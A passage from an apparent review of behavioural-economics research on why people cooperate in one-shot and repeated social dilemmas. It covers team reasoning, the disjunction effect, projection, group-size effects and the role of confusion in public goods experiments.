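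The model's weak point is its formula for the probability of desertion. Capraro acknowledges that there are many ways to compare incentive and risk, and nothing in the theory singles out this one. Players must also keep to the restricted set of strategies, although each could earn more by leaving it. The model's prediction for the earlier prisoner's dilemma also differs from Bacharach's. The incentive and the risk there are both 1, so the probability of desertion is one half and the coalition forecast is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5. Selfish play gives 2, so Capraro's players always defect, whereas Bacharach's team reasoners cooperate if there are enough of them.

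### Free-riders with nobody to exploit

In a 2005 experiment, Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni found that the least cooperative participants gave more when they knew they were grouped with each other than in mixed groups. They may have realised that there was nobody to exploit, so they could make money only by cooperating. This reasoning is called a group-cooperation heuristic. Alternatively, some of them may have hoped their partners were really pessimistic conditional cooperators, which would make it worth building a reputation, as in the model of Kreps and colleagues.

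Nagatsu, Larsen and colleagues (2018), in *Making good cider out of bad apples*, tried to separate the two. They had 227 people in Denmark fill in a contribution table like the one Fischbacher and colleagues used. They classed 49 people as selfish for never giving more than 5 of their 20 points, and 43 of these entered only zeros. Some of the selfish participants and some conditional cooperators then played in the laboratory, each paired with someone of their own type, with 20 points per round and m = 0.75. Each player earned 30 points if both gave everything and 20 if both gave nothing.

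In one condition, each player knew the other's type and knew that the other knew theirs. In the second condition, players knew only their own type. Everyone played ten rounds, then ten more with a new partner. Before each of the later rounds, each player told the partner how much she expected the partner to give. These statements were not binding, and players were not paid for them.

| Average contribution out of 20 | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 11 | Round 18 | Round 19 | Round 20 |
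|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, types known (10 people) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 12.1 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 0.2 |
| Selfish, types unknown (8 people) | 10.3 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Conditional cooperators, types known (12 people) | 15.0 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Conditional cooperators, types unknown (16 people) | 13.3 | 10.8 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 13.1 |

In the first ten rounds, knowing that they were both selfish didn't make people cooperate. Once they could also state their expectations, their contributions climbed until all ten gave everything in round 18. In the last round, nine gave nothing and one gave 2 points, even though they had just told each other they expected 16 points on average.

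Nagatsu and colleagues explain this by solution thinking, an idea from the philosopher Adam Morton. A player sees that full cooperation is the obvious solution to their shared problem and believes her partner sees this too. She works out what each of them must do, believes her partner has done the same, and does her part. When the players know each other's type, the solution is obvious because neither can hope to exploit the other. A high stated expectation then shows that the partner has seen the solution too.

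The sudden drop in the last round suggests that players gave to make money, not because they were team reasoning in Bacharach's sense. For each point given, the giver lost 0.25 points and the partner gained 0.75, so giving was still best for the pair in round 20. A team reasoner who cared about the pair's total would have kept giving.

Nagatsu and colleagues argue that reputation-building can't explain the cooperation, because the players knew they were both selfish, but this may be too strong. The table measured what people would do in a single round, and someone who gives nothing in one round may still return cooperation in a ten-round game because doing so earns them more. Exchanging expectations could have convinced players that their partners would do this.

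In the second half, before the last round, each of the five pairs of selfish people who knew each other's type gave more on average than any of the four pairs who didn't. The p-value was 0.008, the smallest possible with so few pairs, so chance differences between pairs are an unlikely explanation. But each condition had only one session, so anything unusual about that session would look like an effect of the information. The new pairs also weren't fully independent, since their members had all played with others from the same session. And the stated expectations always came in the second half, so the experiment can't show whether they would work on people without ten rounds of experience. A sample this small can reveal a large effect worth testing again, but it can't show how large or common the effect is among free-riders in general.

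### Direct tests of team reasoning

*Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) describes the 2008 study by Colman, Pulford and Rose as the first published experiment designed to test the theory. In the first part of the experiment, 81 people read four short stories and chose how much money to assign to themselves and to an anonymous partner. Each person earned what they assigned to themselves plus what their partner assigned to them. In every story, one option gave the chooser the most and another gave the pair the most.

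| Story | Cost to the chooser of picking the pair's best option | Gain to the partner | Chose the pair's best | Chose their own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money for charity | £1 | £2 | 59% | 35% |
| Protesting against a crop trial | £2 | £3 | 49% | 36% |
| Entering a prize draw | £1 | £4 | 23% | 54% |
| Playing poker | £1 | £3 | 22% | 59% |

A fixed concern for others can't explain this pattern. Giving up a pound helped the partner most in the prize draw, yet far fewer people did so there than in the charity story. The stories seem to have changed how people saw the problem, as Bacharach would expect. But they may also have changed how much people cared about the partner, who was a best friend in the charity story and a classmate in the poker one.

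The second part used five games without stories, each with three options. Every game had a single Nash equilibrium and another outcome that was better for both players. Between 53% and 86% of people chose the option leading to the better outcome. At least three-quarters of these people expected their partner to choose it too, so by their own expectations they could have earned £1 more by switching. In one game the equilibrium choice was a dominant strategy, yet 54% rejected it.

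Colman and colleagues conclude that these people were maximising the pair's payoff. But switching would have cost the partner £2 or £3, so anyone who valued a pound for the partner more than 50p for themselves would have made the same choice. Some people may also have used a simpler rule, choosing the option with the highest average payoff against a partner who chooses at random. The game with 86% is the only one in which the cooperative option alone is best by that rule.

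Later experiments tried to separate team reasoning from such rivals, with mixed results. Colman and Gold report that one of two 2010 experiments by Bardsley and others strongly supported team reasoning, while the other supported a theory in which people reason only a few steps about each other. A 2014 study by Colman, Pulford and Lawrence found signs of both, but one-step reasoning predicted choices best. In 2017, Pulford and others tested six theories on a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to cooperate or stop, and team reasoning was one of two theories that the results did not rule out.

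Butler's 2012 experiments bear most directly on social dilemmas because they included many prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. The choices were broadly consistent with team reasoning, but the share of people who cooperated didn't follow the values of w that Butler calculated for each game using Bacharach's model. The evidence therefore supports the general idea that people look for a good joint outcome more strongly than it supports Bacharach's account of when they act on it.

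### Whether it is rational to think as a group

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the argument for rational cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". If the payoffs represent everything the players want, a player who cooperates is choosing what she wants less, so if she wants to cooperate, the payoffs must be wrong.

Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs show what each player wants as an individual. A player who thinks as a member of the pair uses a different set of payoffs, which represent what the pair wants. It is valid to reason from "I want this" to "I should do that", and from "we want this" to "we should do that", but the conclusions differ because the two arguments start from different assumptions about who is acting.

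This still leaves open why a player should count herself as part of the pair. Bacharach and Sugden both deny that rationality can settle the matter. Bacharach thinks identifying with a group happens to a person, while Sugden thinks she chooses it. On Sugden's view, she can't judge that choice by how well it serves her goals, because she must first decide whether the goals that count are hers or the group's.

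The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a person can see that a group she belongs to would bring about results she prefers to anything she could achieve alone, and that this is a reason to act as part of it. This argument has trouble with the prisoner's dilemma, where a player best serves her personal goals if her partner identifies with the pair and she doesn't. Gold and Colman also ask why personal goals should have priority once groups can have goals too.

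Another answer is to fix the goal in advance. Donald Regan proposed that everyone should join with whoever else is willing to cooperate in producing the best consequences for all. Anyone who accepts this aim has a clear reason to act with others, but the aim is moral, and Regan doesn't show that a rational person must adopt it. David Gauthier has argued that rational players must look for outcomes that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off, because people could agree to live together on those terms. He recognises that he has no argument that rationality requires this. Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can find such an argument, and think that a case for identifying with a group will have to be moral.

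They do weaken the objection by pointing out that individual rationality has a similar gap. A person makes each choice at a particular moment, and what she wants then may conflict with what she wants later. Someone who studies tonight for an exam next month is acting as part of a larger whole, her life over time. Most people think this is reasonable, even though tonight's self gets none of the benefit. If that self can treat the whole person's goals as her own, it is less obvious that a person can't do the same with a group's goals.

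### A shortcut or a different standard

Team reasoning can look like a heuristic, but it gives a different account of why people cooperate. A player who searches for the best joint outcome doesn't have to predict what others expect of her, and Colman and Gold suggest that this takes less mental effort than rival kinds of strategic reasoning. One of the rules of thumb that Callaway and colleagues studied also leads to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, though, a player who cooperates in a single round is making a mistake by her own standards. A team reasoner who cooperates in that round knows that defecting would earn her more but doesn't count that as a reason to defect, so she isn't making a mistake.

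The two views are compatible if they describe different things. Karpus and Gold treat team reasoning as an account of what people are trying to achieve and why their choices make sense, not of how the brain arrives at those choices. Hurley likewise thought that crude rules could lead people to act as a rational group would. But the details of the rule matter. *Choosing to Cooperate*, a 2020 simulation study inspired by Bacharach, has players adjust their probability of cooperating to what they see their teammates do. This rule produced high cooperation in many settings, but players who follow it match each other without asking what would be best for the team.

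Bounded rationality also enters Bacharach's theory earlier, when players frame the game. They reason correctly within a frame, but they don't choose it, and while they see the game one way they can't weigh that view against the other. Someone who sees only "us" may never consider double-crossing her partner, while someone who sees only "me" may never notice that both could do better. The selfish pairs in Denmark don't fit this account well. They cooperated fully in round 18 and almost all stopped in round 20, so they were evidently still aware of their own interests while they cooperated.

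## Tests that separate the explanations: known choices, stated beliefs and group size

People may cooperate in a single round because they reason as members of a team, because they project their own choice onto others, or because they match what they expect others to do. The amount of cooperation therefore does little to distinguish these explanations. But people who reason in these three ways should respond differently to learning the other player's choice and to joining a larger group, and their expectations should relate differently to their choices.

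| Explanation | Cooperation when the other's choice is unknown | Why cooperators expect more cooperation | Cooperation in a larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish planning or reputation | None in a single round | They hope to influence later rounds | None in a single round |
| Projection | Higher than when the choice is known | They cooperate, so they expect others to | Higher if each member's return stays the same |
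| Matching others | Between the rates for a known defector and a known cooperator | They expect others to cooperate, so they do too | Depends on what they expect of a larger group |
| Team reasoning | No higher than with a known cooperator | They may want assurance before doing their part | Depends on whether they still think as "us" |
| Fixed concern for others | About the same | No particular reason | Higher if each member's return stays the same |

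Learning from payoffs and copying what is popular, including social sampling, both depend on earlier rounds, so neither predicts anything about a first encounter with strangers.

### Learning what the other player chose

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) found that many people defect when they know the other player's choice, whichever it is, but cooperate when they don't know it. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, the participants played a series of single-round prisoner's dilemmas against different opponents, and were sometimes told the opponent's choice first, supposedly as a bonus. The cooperation rates usually quoted from the experiment are 3% against a known defector, 16% against a known cooperator and 37% when the opponent's choice was unknown.

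Psychologists call this pattern the disjunction effect. It conflicts with the sure-thing principle, under which a person who would do something if she knew an event had happened, and would also do it if she knew it hadn't, should do it when she doesn't know.

Matching can't produce this pattern. Someone who returns cooperation for cooperation should cooperate most often when she knows that the other player has cooperated, and less often when she doesn't know. Matching does explain why people cooperated more with known cooperators than with known defectors, but that difference was only 13 percentage points.

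Projection predicts the effect because a player's choice is evidence about her opponent's only while she doesn't know what he chose. In the earlier example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player cooperates because she is 80% sure that her opponent will choose as she does. Once she learns his choice, she defects either way, because defecting gets her 5 instead of 3 if he cooperated and 1 instead of 0 if he defected.

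Shafir and Tversky's explanation is that people often fail to think through each possibility when they don't know what the other player chose. A player who doesn't consider cooperation and defection by the other separately may not notice that defecting pays her more in both cases. Like projection, this explanation predicts more cooperation when the other's choice is unknown, so the disjunction effect is evidence against matching but doesn't show that people project.

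### How well the disjunction effect has held up

Many researchers have looked for the disjunction effect by comparing overall cooperation rates, which can be misleading. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, show that a group's overall rates can show the effect even if no member violates the sure-thing principle. Their example concerns gambling, but the same can happen in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose half of the players defect only against a known defector, the other half defect only against a known cooperator, and all of them cooperate when they don't know the other player's choice. Cooperation is then 50% in each of the known cases and 100% in the unknown one, although no player violates the principle.

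Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive a stricter test. Anyone who follows the sure-thing principle and cooperates without knowing the other player's choice must also cooperate in at least one of the two cases where she knows it. The cooperation rate when the choice is unknown therefore can't exceed the sum of the rates when the other player is known to have cooperated and known to have defected. The figures quoted from Shafir and Tversky fail this test, since the rate for unknown choices is 37% and the other two sum to only 19% (16% + 3%). At least 18% of the choices must have come from people who cooperated only because they didn't know the other player's choice.

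Later results are weaker. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven prisoner's dilemma games, but only four showed the most cooperation when the other player's choice was unknown. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent experiment, which found the pattern again in 72 students who each played 150 rounds.

| Cooperation rate | Known defector | Known cooperator | Unknown | Sum of the two known rates |
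|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% | 19% |
| Seven games, average | 18% | 23% | 28% | 41% |
| Xin and colleagues | 20% | 30% | 36% | 50% |

All seven games pass the stricter test, as do the results of Xin and colleagues. But even the weaker pattern is a problem for matching. If cooperation is higher with an unknown opponent than with a known cooperator, some people must be cooperating with the unknown opponent and defecting against the known cooperator. To be consistent, they would have to cooperate with known defectors, which is the opposite of matching.

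Xin and colleagues' experiment also has weaknesses. The researchers excluded 19 of the original 91 participants for answering very quickly or very consistently, which may have removed some people who always defected. Participants believed they were playing other people, but the opponents didn't exist. Each set of payoffs appeared in only one condition, so nobody can check whether a person made inconsistent choices in the same game.

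The response times offer a clue about what changes when people learn the other player's choice. Xin and colleagues used a model in which a person starts with a leaning towards one option and gathers evidence until she has enough to decide. Learning that the other player had defected shifted the initial leaning towards defection. Learning that the other player had cooperated did not change the initial leaning, but people then gathered evidence for defecting faster than when they didn't know the other's choice. This fits Shafir and Tversky's idea that people see the advantage of defecting more clearly when they have only one possibility to consider. It also fits projection, which no longer gives a player a reason to cooperate once she knows the other's choice.

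Some psychologists go further and argue that the disjunction effect breaks the law of total probability, by which the overall chance of an event must lie between its chances in each possible case. They have used the mathematics of quantum theory to describe the effect, and Busemeyer, Asano and Lu (2025) compare eight such models in *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games*. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens reply that the effect doesn't break the law, because the law relates probabilities within one situation, whereas telling people what the other player chose creates a new situation in which they may reasonably behave differently. Quantum models may still describe the choices well, but the disjunction effect doesn't require them.

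### Whether expectations come before choices

People who cooperate usually expect more cooperation from others than defectors do. They may be matching, in which case the expectation comes first and makes them more willing to cooperate, or projecting, in which case they choose first and expect others to choose the same way. A third factor could also produce the correlation. For example, growing up among generous people might make a person both generous and trusting.

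Changing the payoffs doesn't show whether people's expectations about others lead to their own choices or follow from them. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) compared four prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation rose as the reward for mutual cooperation increased, and participants' expectations closely matched the actual rise. They may have cooperated more because they expected others to find the higher reward attractive, or they may have found it attractive themselves and assumed that others would agree.

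Asking people what they expect may also change the decision that researchers want to understand. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found a disjunction effect when participants stated their own beliefs about the other player's choice instead of learning it from the experimenter. Busemeyer and colleagues include the influence of predictions on later actions among the puzzling findings that their models need to explain.

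The volunteer's dilemma is a cleaner test because matching the other player's choice is a bad idea there. Only one person needs to volunteer, so if people first formed an expectation and then responded to it sensibly, those who expected others to volunteer would volunteer less.

Krueger and colleagues found the opposite when they asked 703 people how likely they and the other person were to volunteer. In the versions with electric shocks, people who rated their own chance of volunteering ten points higher expected the other's to be about five points higher. This held at every social distance, from the closest friend to a mere acquaintance, and regardless of which question came first. Dawes's calculation, which treats one's own choice as a single observation, would justify a difference of only about three points.

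In a further study, Krueger and colleagues asked 296 people to imagine that the other person had either a 20% or an 80% chance of volunteering, and then to say how likely they were to volunteer themselves. The shocks were the same as for their Swiss students. Volunteering meant one shock, while holding back meant an expected 1.6 shocks if the other person had a 20% chance of volunteering and 0.4 if the chance was 80%.

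| Likelihood of volunteering | Other has a 20% chance | Other has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| With the closest person | 72% | 51% |
| With a distant acquaintance | 60% | 35% |
| Best choice for a selfish player | 100% | 0% |

People who were given an expectation tended to choose the opposite of what they were told to expect, as they should, whereas the expectations people formed themselves correlated positively with their choices. This positive correlation therefore can't come from people responding to their expectations. The obvious explanation is projection, in which people assume others will choose as they do, though a third factor such as general trust could have the same effect. The shocks were also imaginary, and participants answered for both chances, which may have prompted them to give different answers.

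In prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, beliefs clearly affect choices. Xin and colleagues' participants cooperated ten percentage points more often with a known cooperator than with a known defector. Fischbacher and colleagues introduced contribution tables, which also fix what the others give, so a student's answers can't influence her belief about them. In the later study by Fischbacher and Gächter, students matched others more closely in play than in their tables. Projection could explain part of that gap, because students who wanted to give more may also have expected more from others, which would make matching in play look stronger than it was.

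However, people with the same beliefs about the other players can cooperate at different rates depending on the options they have. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Heuer and Orland (2019) let some participants choose a probability of cooperating, while others had to choose one action outright. The researchers expected the first group to cooperate more because its members could match their choices to their beliefs more precisely. That group cooperated less, even after the researchers accounted for what participants believed about the other players.

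Assigning people a choice and seeing whether their expectations follow would not be a fair test of projection, because an assigned choice doesn't reflect the player's own inclinations. If her expectations still moved towards the assigned choice, she would more likely be justifying what she had done than inferring anything from it.

### What changes in a larger group

The effect of group size on cooperation depends on how the payoffs change as members join. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, tested this with two single-round games played online. In a public goods game, each player had 10 cents and m was 0.5, in groups of either four or 40. In a prisoner's dilemma for two or 11 players, each could keep 10 cents or give them up to provide 30 cents for the others to share. With 11 players, each of the other ten received 3 cents.

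Between 62 and 78 people took part in each condition. In the public goods game, the average contribution rose from 39% of the endowment in groups of four to 69% in groups of 40, and the share of people who gave nothing fell from 48% to 21%. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 41% with two players to 26% with 11.

| Game and group size | Cost of giving 10 cents | Gain to the others together | Projection needed (q) | Cooperative equilibrium | Observed |
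|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 5 cents | 15 cents | 0.33 | 0% | 39% |
| Public goods, 40 | 5 cents | 195 cents | 0.03 | 35% | 69% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 2 | 10 cents | 30 cents | 0.33 | 50% | 41% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 11 | 10 cents | 30 cents | 0.33 | 0% | 26% |

Let q be how much more likely a player thinks each of the others is to cooperate if she cooperates than if she doesn't. The projection threshold is the value q must exceed for her to gain by cooperating. In the 11-player prisoner's dilemma, cooperation by each of the ten others is worth 3 cents to her, so projection adds an expected 30q cents. It adds the same amount in the two-player game, where the other player's cooperation is worth 30 cents. The threshold is one third in both games. Projection therefore correctly predicts similar cooperation in the two small groups and a rise in the large public goods game,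 but it doesn't predict the fall in the large prisoner's dilemma.

Projection can explain the fall in cooperation if people project less onto ten strangers than onto one. It would still explain the result in the public goods game, where even very weak projection is enough in a group of 40. But Barcelo and Capraro didn't measure projection, so this assumption was added after the fact to fit the results. Matching could also fit both results if people expected more cooperation from a large group in one game and less in the other, but it would still have to explain where those expectations came from.

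A player who cares about the others' total earnings faces the same thresholds as one who projects. In both games, q equals the cost to the giver divided by the gain to the others. A player who values each cent for someone else at some fraction of a cent for herself gives when that fraction is above q. Simple altruism therefore explains the same results as projection and fails on the same one, so changing the group size can't separate them. The disjunction effect can, because someone who would defect against both a known cooperator and a known defector has no altruistic reason to cooperate when she doesn't know the other player's choice.

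Dislike of inequality has the reverse problem. Barcelo and Capraro show that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of it predicts the fall in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but no change in the public goods game. A model that combines concern for total earnings with dislike of inequality predicts both changes correctly, but it needs two adjustable parameters.

The cooperative equilibrium correctly predicts the direction of both effects without any adjustable parameters, but it predicts the amount of cooperation poorly. With these payoffs, the predicted chance that another player deserts the coalition is one third in every condition except the group of 40. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the model therefore predicts cooperation half of the time. With 11 players, the chance that all ten others stay is (2/3)^10, or about 2%, so the model predicts that everyone defects, but a quarter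 of people cooperated. In the four-player public goods game, the forecast payoff from the coalition is 9.4 cents, just below the 10 cents a player gets from selfish play. The model therefore predicts no contributions, although people gave 39% of what they had.

The fall in the prisoner's dilemma (p = 0.04) is also less certain than the rise in the public goods game (p = 0.0002). Barcelo and Capraro used only two group sizes, so they can't show whether cooperation declines steadily as groups grow. They cite an experiment with repeated games in which pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three cooperated no less than groups of four or five. The difference may have more to do with facing one identifiable partner than with the number of players.

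### Separating group size from the return

Shank, Kashima and colleagues (2015), in *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, varied the payoffs and group size within a single game. Their 390 participants played 31 rounds of a public goods game in fixed groups of two or five, keeping or contributing 100 points each round. For the groups of five, the researchers kept either the return to each member (m) or the multiplier on the pool the same as for the groups of two.

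| Players | Multiplier | m | Cost to the giver ÷ gain to the others | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 35% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 16% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 24% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 61% |

With the multiplier fixed, larger groups cooperated less. With m fixed, they cooperated more at the lower return and about equally at the higher one. The ratio of cost to gain explains most of this. Cooperation was around 60% in the three conditions with a ratio of 0.25 or lower, and between 16% and 35% in the others. The main exception is that pairs with a ratio of 0.67 cooperated more than groups of five with a ratio of 0.53. This again hints that pairs behave differently from larger groups, but with fewer than 20 groups in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

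Because people played many rounds, they could also have learned from their payoffs. Burton-Chellew and West's measure of a player's influence on her own earnings equals r/(1 + r), where r is the same ratio. A low ratio makes contributing attractive to altruists and projectors, and makes the cost of contributing hard for a learner to detect. Experiments that change only the return and the number of players therefore can't tell these three explanations apart, however large the sample. But Barcelo and Capraro's single-round games show that the return and group size matter before anyone could learn.

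### Whether one explanation can fit everyone

No account in the opening table predicts all of these results alone. The figures quoted from Shafir and Tversky show roughly what mixture would be needed. The 3% who cooperated with known defectors might cooperate with anyone. Another 13% cooperated with known cooperators, as matchers would. If both groups also cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice, a further 21% must have cooperated only when they didn't know, either because they projected or because they hadn't thought the problem through. The remaining 63% defected in every case. If the matchers were instead pessimistic and defected when they didn't know, the 21% would rise to 34% and the 63% would fall to 50%.

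Other experiments also suggest that people differ. At least a week before the games, Xin and colleagues measured how much participants cared about other people's earnings. They compared cooperation when the opponent's choice was unknown with the average for the two cases in which it was known. The difference was about 12 percentage points for people with a moderate or strong concern for others, but only 4 points for the 12 most selfish participants, too little to distinguish from zero. Shank and colleagues simulated players who cared about their own earnings, those of others and equality, and assumed that a third of the population always free-rode. One of the 67 combinations of weights they tried reproduced the pattern in their data, but without the free-riders, the simulated players cooperated much more than the real ones.

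But the percentages above need not describe separate groups of people, because a person may reason differently from one game to the next. Cobo-López, Godoy-Lorite and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal prediction of decisions and model selection in social dilemmas*, studied 541 people who played an average of 14 two-player games each, with changing payoffs and opponents. Only some of the games were prisoner's dilemmas. The researchers used a computer to group the people and games by the choices people had made, then used the groups to predict choices left out of the grouping. These predictions were right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for a model that sorted the games into the four types game theorists distinguish.

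The best sorting divided the players into about 20 groups, and the largest five or six typically contained more than half of them. Cobo-López and colleagues also tried a model in which each person could draw on several strategies, and concluded that people combine a few simple ones. The 21% in Shafir and Tversky's experiment might therefore come from a fifth of the participants, or from most of the participants in a fifth of their games.

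## Does cooperation fall when people understand more or think longer?

Some people who cooperated only when they didn't know the other player's choice may not have noticed that defecting pays more either way. If such oversights cause much of the cooperation in social dilemmas, people should cooperate less when they understand the game better, take longer to decide or reason more skilfully. Experimenters have tested all three predictions, and the results depend heavily on whether the game is played once or repeatedly.

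### Taking away the point of being generous

The selfish choice in a public goods game is to give nothing, so any mistake a confused player makes is a contribution and looks like generosity. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to separate confusion from generosity by changing how participants earned their money.

Everyone played ten rounds with 60 tokens a round and m = 0.5, in groups of five that changed every round. Some participants received their earnings from the game, as usual. Others were paid only according to how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Giving nothing was still the best way to rank first. But the five payments always added up to $4, so contributions could no longer make the group richer, and anyone who still gave had probably misunderstood. A third set of participants saw their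 rank but kept their ordinary earnings, to check whether seeing the rank was enough to change behaviour.

| | Gave something, average over ten rounds | Average contribution, round 1 | Average contribution, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 72% | 56% | 27% |
| Ordinary earnings, rank shown | 57% | 46% | 9% |
| Paid by rank | 26% | 33% | 5% |

Of the 72% who gave something in the ordinary game, Andreoni therefore attributes at least 26 percentage points to confusion and at least 31, the gap between the last two rows, to kindness, his word for social motives of every sort. The remaining 15 points could come from either, because information about rank may have made the incentives clearer or made people more competitive. The payment rule was also harder to follow than the usual one, which may have added some confusion.

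Confusion seemed to fade quickly. The share of people paid by rank who gave something fell from 65% in the first round to 7.5% in the last, while in the ordinary game it fell only from 80% to 55%. By the end, most contributors in the ordinary game apparently knew that giving cost them money. Andreoni suggested that contributions decline because kind people become frustrated with the others, and that learning the incentives may have little to do with it.

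In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) reached the opposite conclusion about the decline. Twenty students played an ordinary ten-round game in groups of four, with 50 tokens a round and m = 0.5. Another 32 each played with three computer players. Before every decision, these students learned how much the computers would contribute in total, and that nothing they did would change it. Each token they contributed cost them half a cent and helped nobody.

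The students gave 28.6% of their tokens when playing with computers and 52.8% when playing with people, so confusion could account for about 54% of the cooperation in the ordinary game. Contributions fell from 46% to 14% with computers, but only from 62% to 51% with people. Houser and Kurzban conclude that the whole decline in the ordinary game comes from people becoming less confused.

That conclusion assumes that confusion faded equally fast in both games. If it did, contributions from social motives must have more than doubled, from 16% of the endowment in the first round to 37% in the last, which would be strange as the group became less generous. It seems more likely that students learned faster with the computers, whose contributions they knew in advance. Houser and Kurzban say that the incentives may have been easier to see in that condition. Their ordinary game also had only five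 groups, and contributions fell much less than in Andreoni's experiment. The two experiments give more similar estimates of the overall amount of confusion than of how it changes.

### People who match computers

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found that participants who misunderstood the game cooperated more, and that the usual control questions didn't guarantee understanding. When people played with computers, the same types of player appeared in about the same proportions as in games with people. These included conditional cooperators, who give more when others do. They seem to care about fairness, but fairness is no reason to match a computer's contributions, because a computer has no use for money. In Oxford University's *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions*, Burton-Chellew says that many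 conditional cooperators appeared to think generosity would make them money.

In a much larger experiment, *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), 845 people in Lausanne each filled in two contribution tables like those of Fischbacher and colleagues, one for a group of people and the other for computers that chose at random. Each player had 20 units, and m was 0.4.

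| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free-riders | 10% | 17% |

Somebody who understood the game and cared about fairness would match people's contributions and give nothing to computers. Only 7% of participants did this, while another 65% matched the contributions of both people and computers. Some participants received a table prefilled with zeros, and 70% of them replaced zeros with contributions to the computers.

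Misunderstanding the payoffs doesn't fully explain why people contribute when they play with computers. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (2022), 616 people played one round with computers, and 82% contributed. At the end of the session, the researchers asked whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. Only 25% correctly answered "no". Of these, 69% had contributed in the first round with computers, compared with 86% of the rest. Some who answered correctly may have worked out the answer during the session, but about half of this 25% still contributed when they played with computers again just before the question.

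These people may have given out of habit. The Lausanne researchers accept that a cooperative instinct, or a norm learned in everyday life, could carry over to computers. Habit and confusion are both limits on reasoning, so either would support the idea that such limits cause cooperation. But explaining the game should affect them differently. Someone who thinks that contributing will earn her more should stop when she learns that it won't, while someone who contributes out of habit may carry on.

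Burton-Chellew and Guérin also tested how people learn during a game. Between the two rounds with computers, participants played nine rounds with each other. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% in groups whose members saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% in groups whose members saw only what the others gave. When people saw both, contributions fell faster than when they saw only the others' contributions. Anyone who understood the game could have worked out their earnings from what the others gave, so also seeing their earnings should have made no difference. The faster fall is consistent with people learning from their payoffs. Contributions also recover after a restart when people know they are playing with computers, so renewed trust in the others can't be the only reason for the recovery Fischbacher and Gächter pointed to.

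*Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) reached a different conclusion about this kind of learning. It compared the standard game with a version in which players had only limited information, and found that simple learning couldn't produce the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

### Explaining the game properly

To test whether people contribute because they don't know that free-riding earns more, an experimenter can tell them that it does. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, did this with 93 students in Munich, in groups of three with 20 points each and m = 0.5. About half read the standard instructions. The rest also read an explanation of why they would earn the most by giving nothing, whatever the others did. They also read that the group would earn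 the most if everyone gave everything, and that anyone who gave more than the others would end up with less than them.

| | Standard instructions | Best strategies explained |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in a single round | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Average over ten rounds | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| Conditional cooperators | 60% | 67% |
| Free-riders | 13% | 18% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since it could reliably detect only a fall of about 3.8 points or more in the single-round contribution. The explanation also barely changed how many control questions students answered correctly, so they may not have understood it. But students who had read that giving costs them money still gave 40% of their points in a single round. If confusion were the main cause of cooperation, that figure should be much closer to zero.

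Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, instead trained people more thoroughly before they played with computers or with other people. Participants couldn't continue until they answered a quiz correctly. After this training, they gave significantly more to people than to computers, and the mix of types also differed. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences are crucial in games with other people, and that those who still gave to computers may have been following a social norm.

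Two replies disputed how well the training had worked. Wang and colleagues had asked participants how much to contribute to earn the most if the others gave a total of 30 units, and at most 4% misunderstood. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in the second of the two studies wrongly answered a different question, taken from Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, about whether the best contribution depends on what others give. Someone who understands the game should get both right. Strømland and colleagues suggest that people may wrongly believe their choice can influence the others within the same round. Capraro and Halpern explain cooperation by a similar belief among their translucent players, so their explanation may cover part of what other researchers call confusion.

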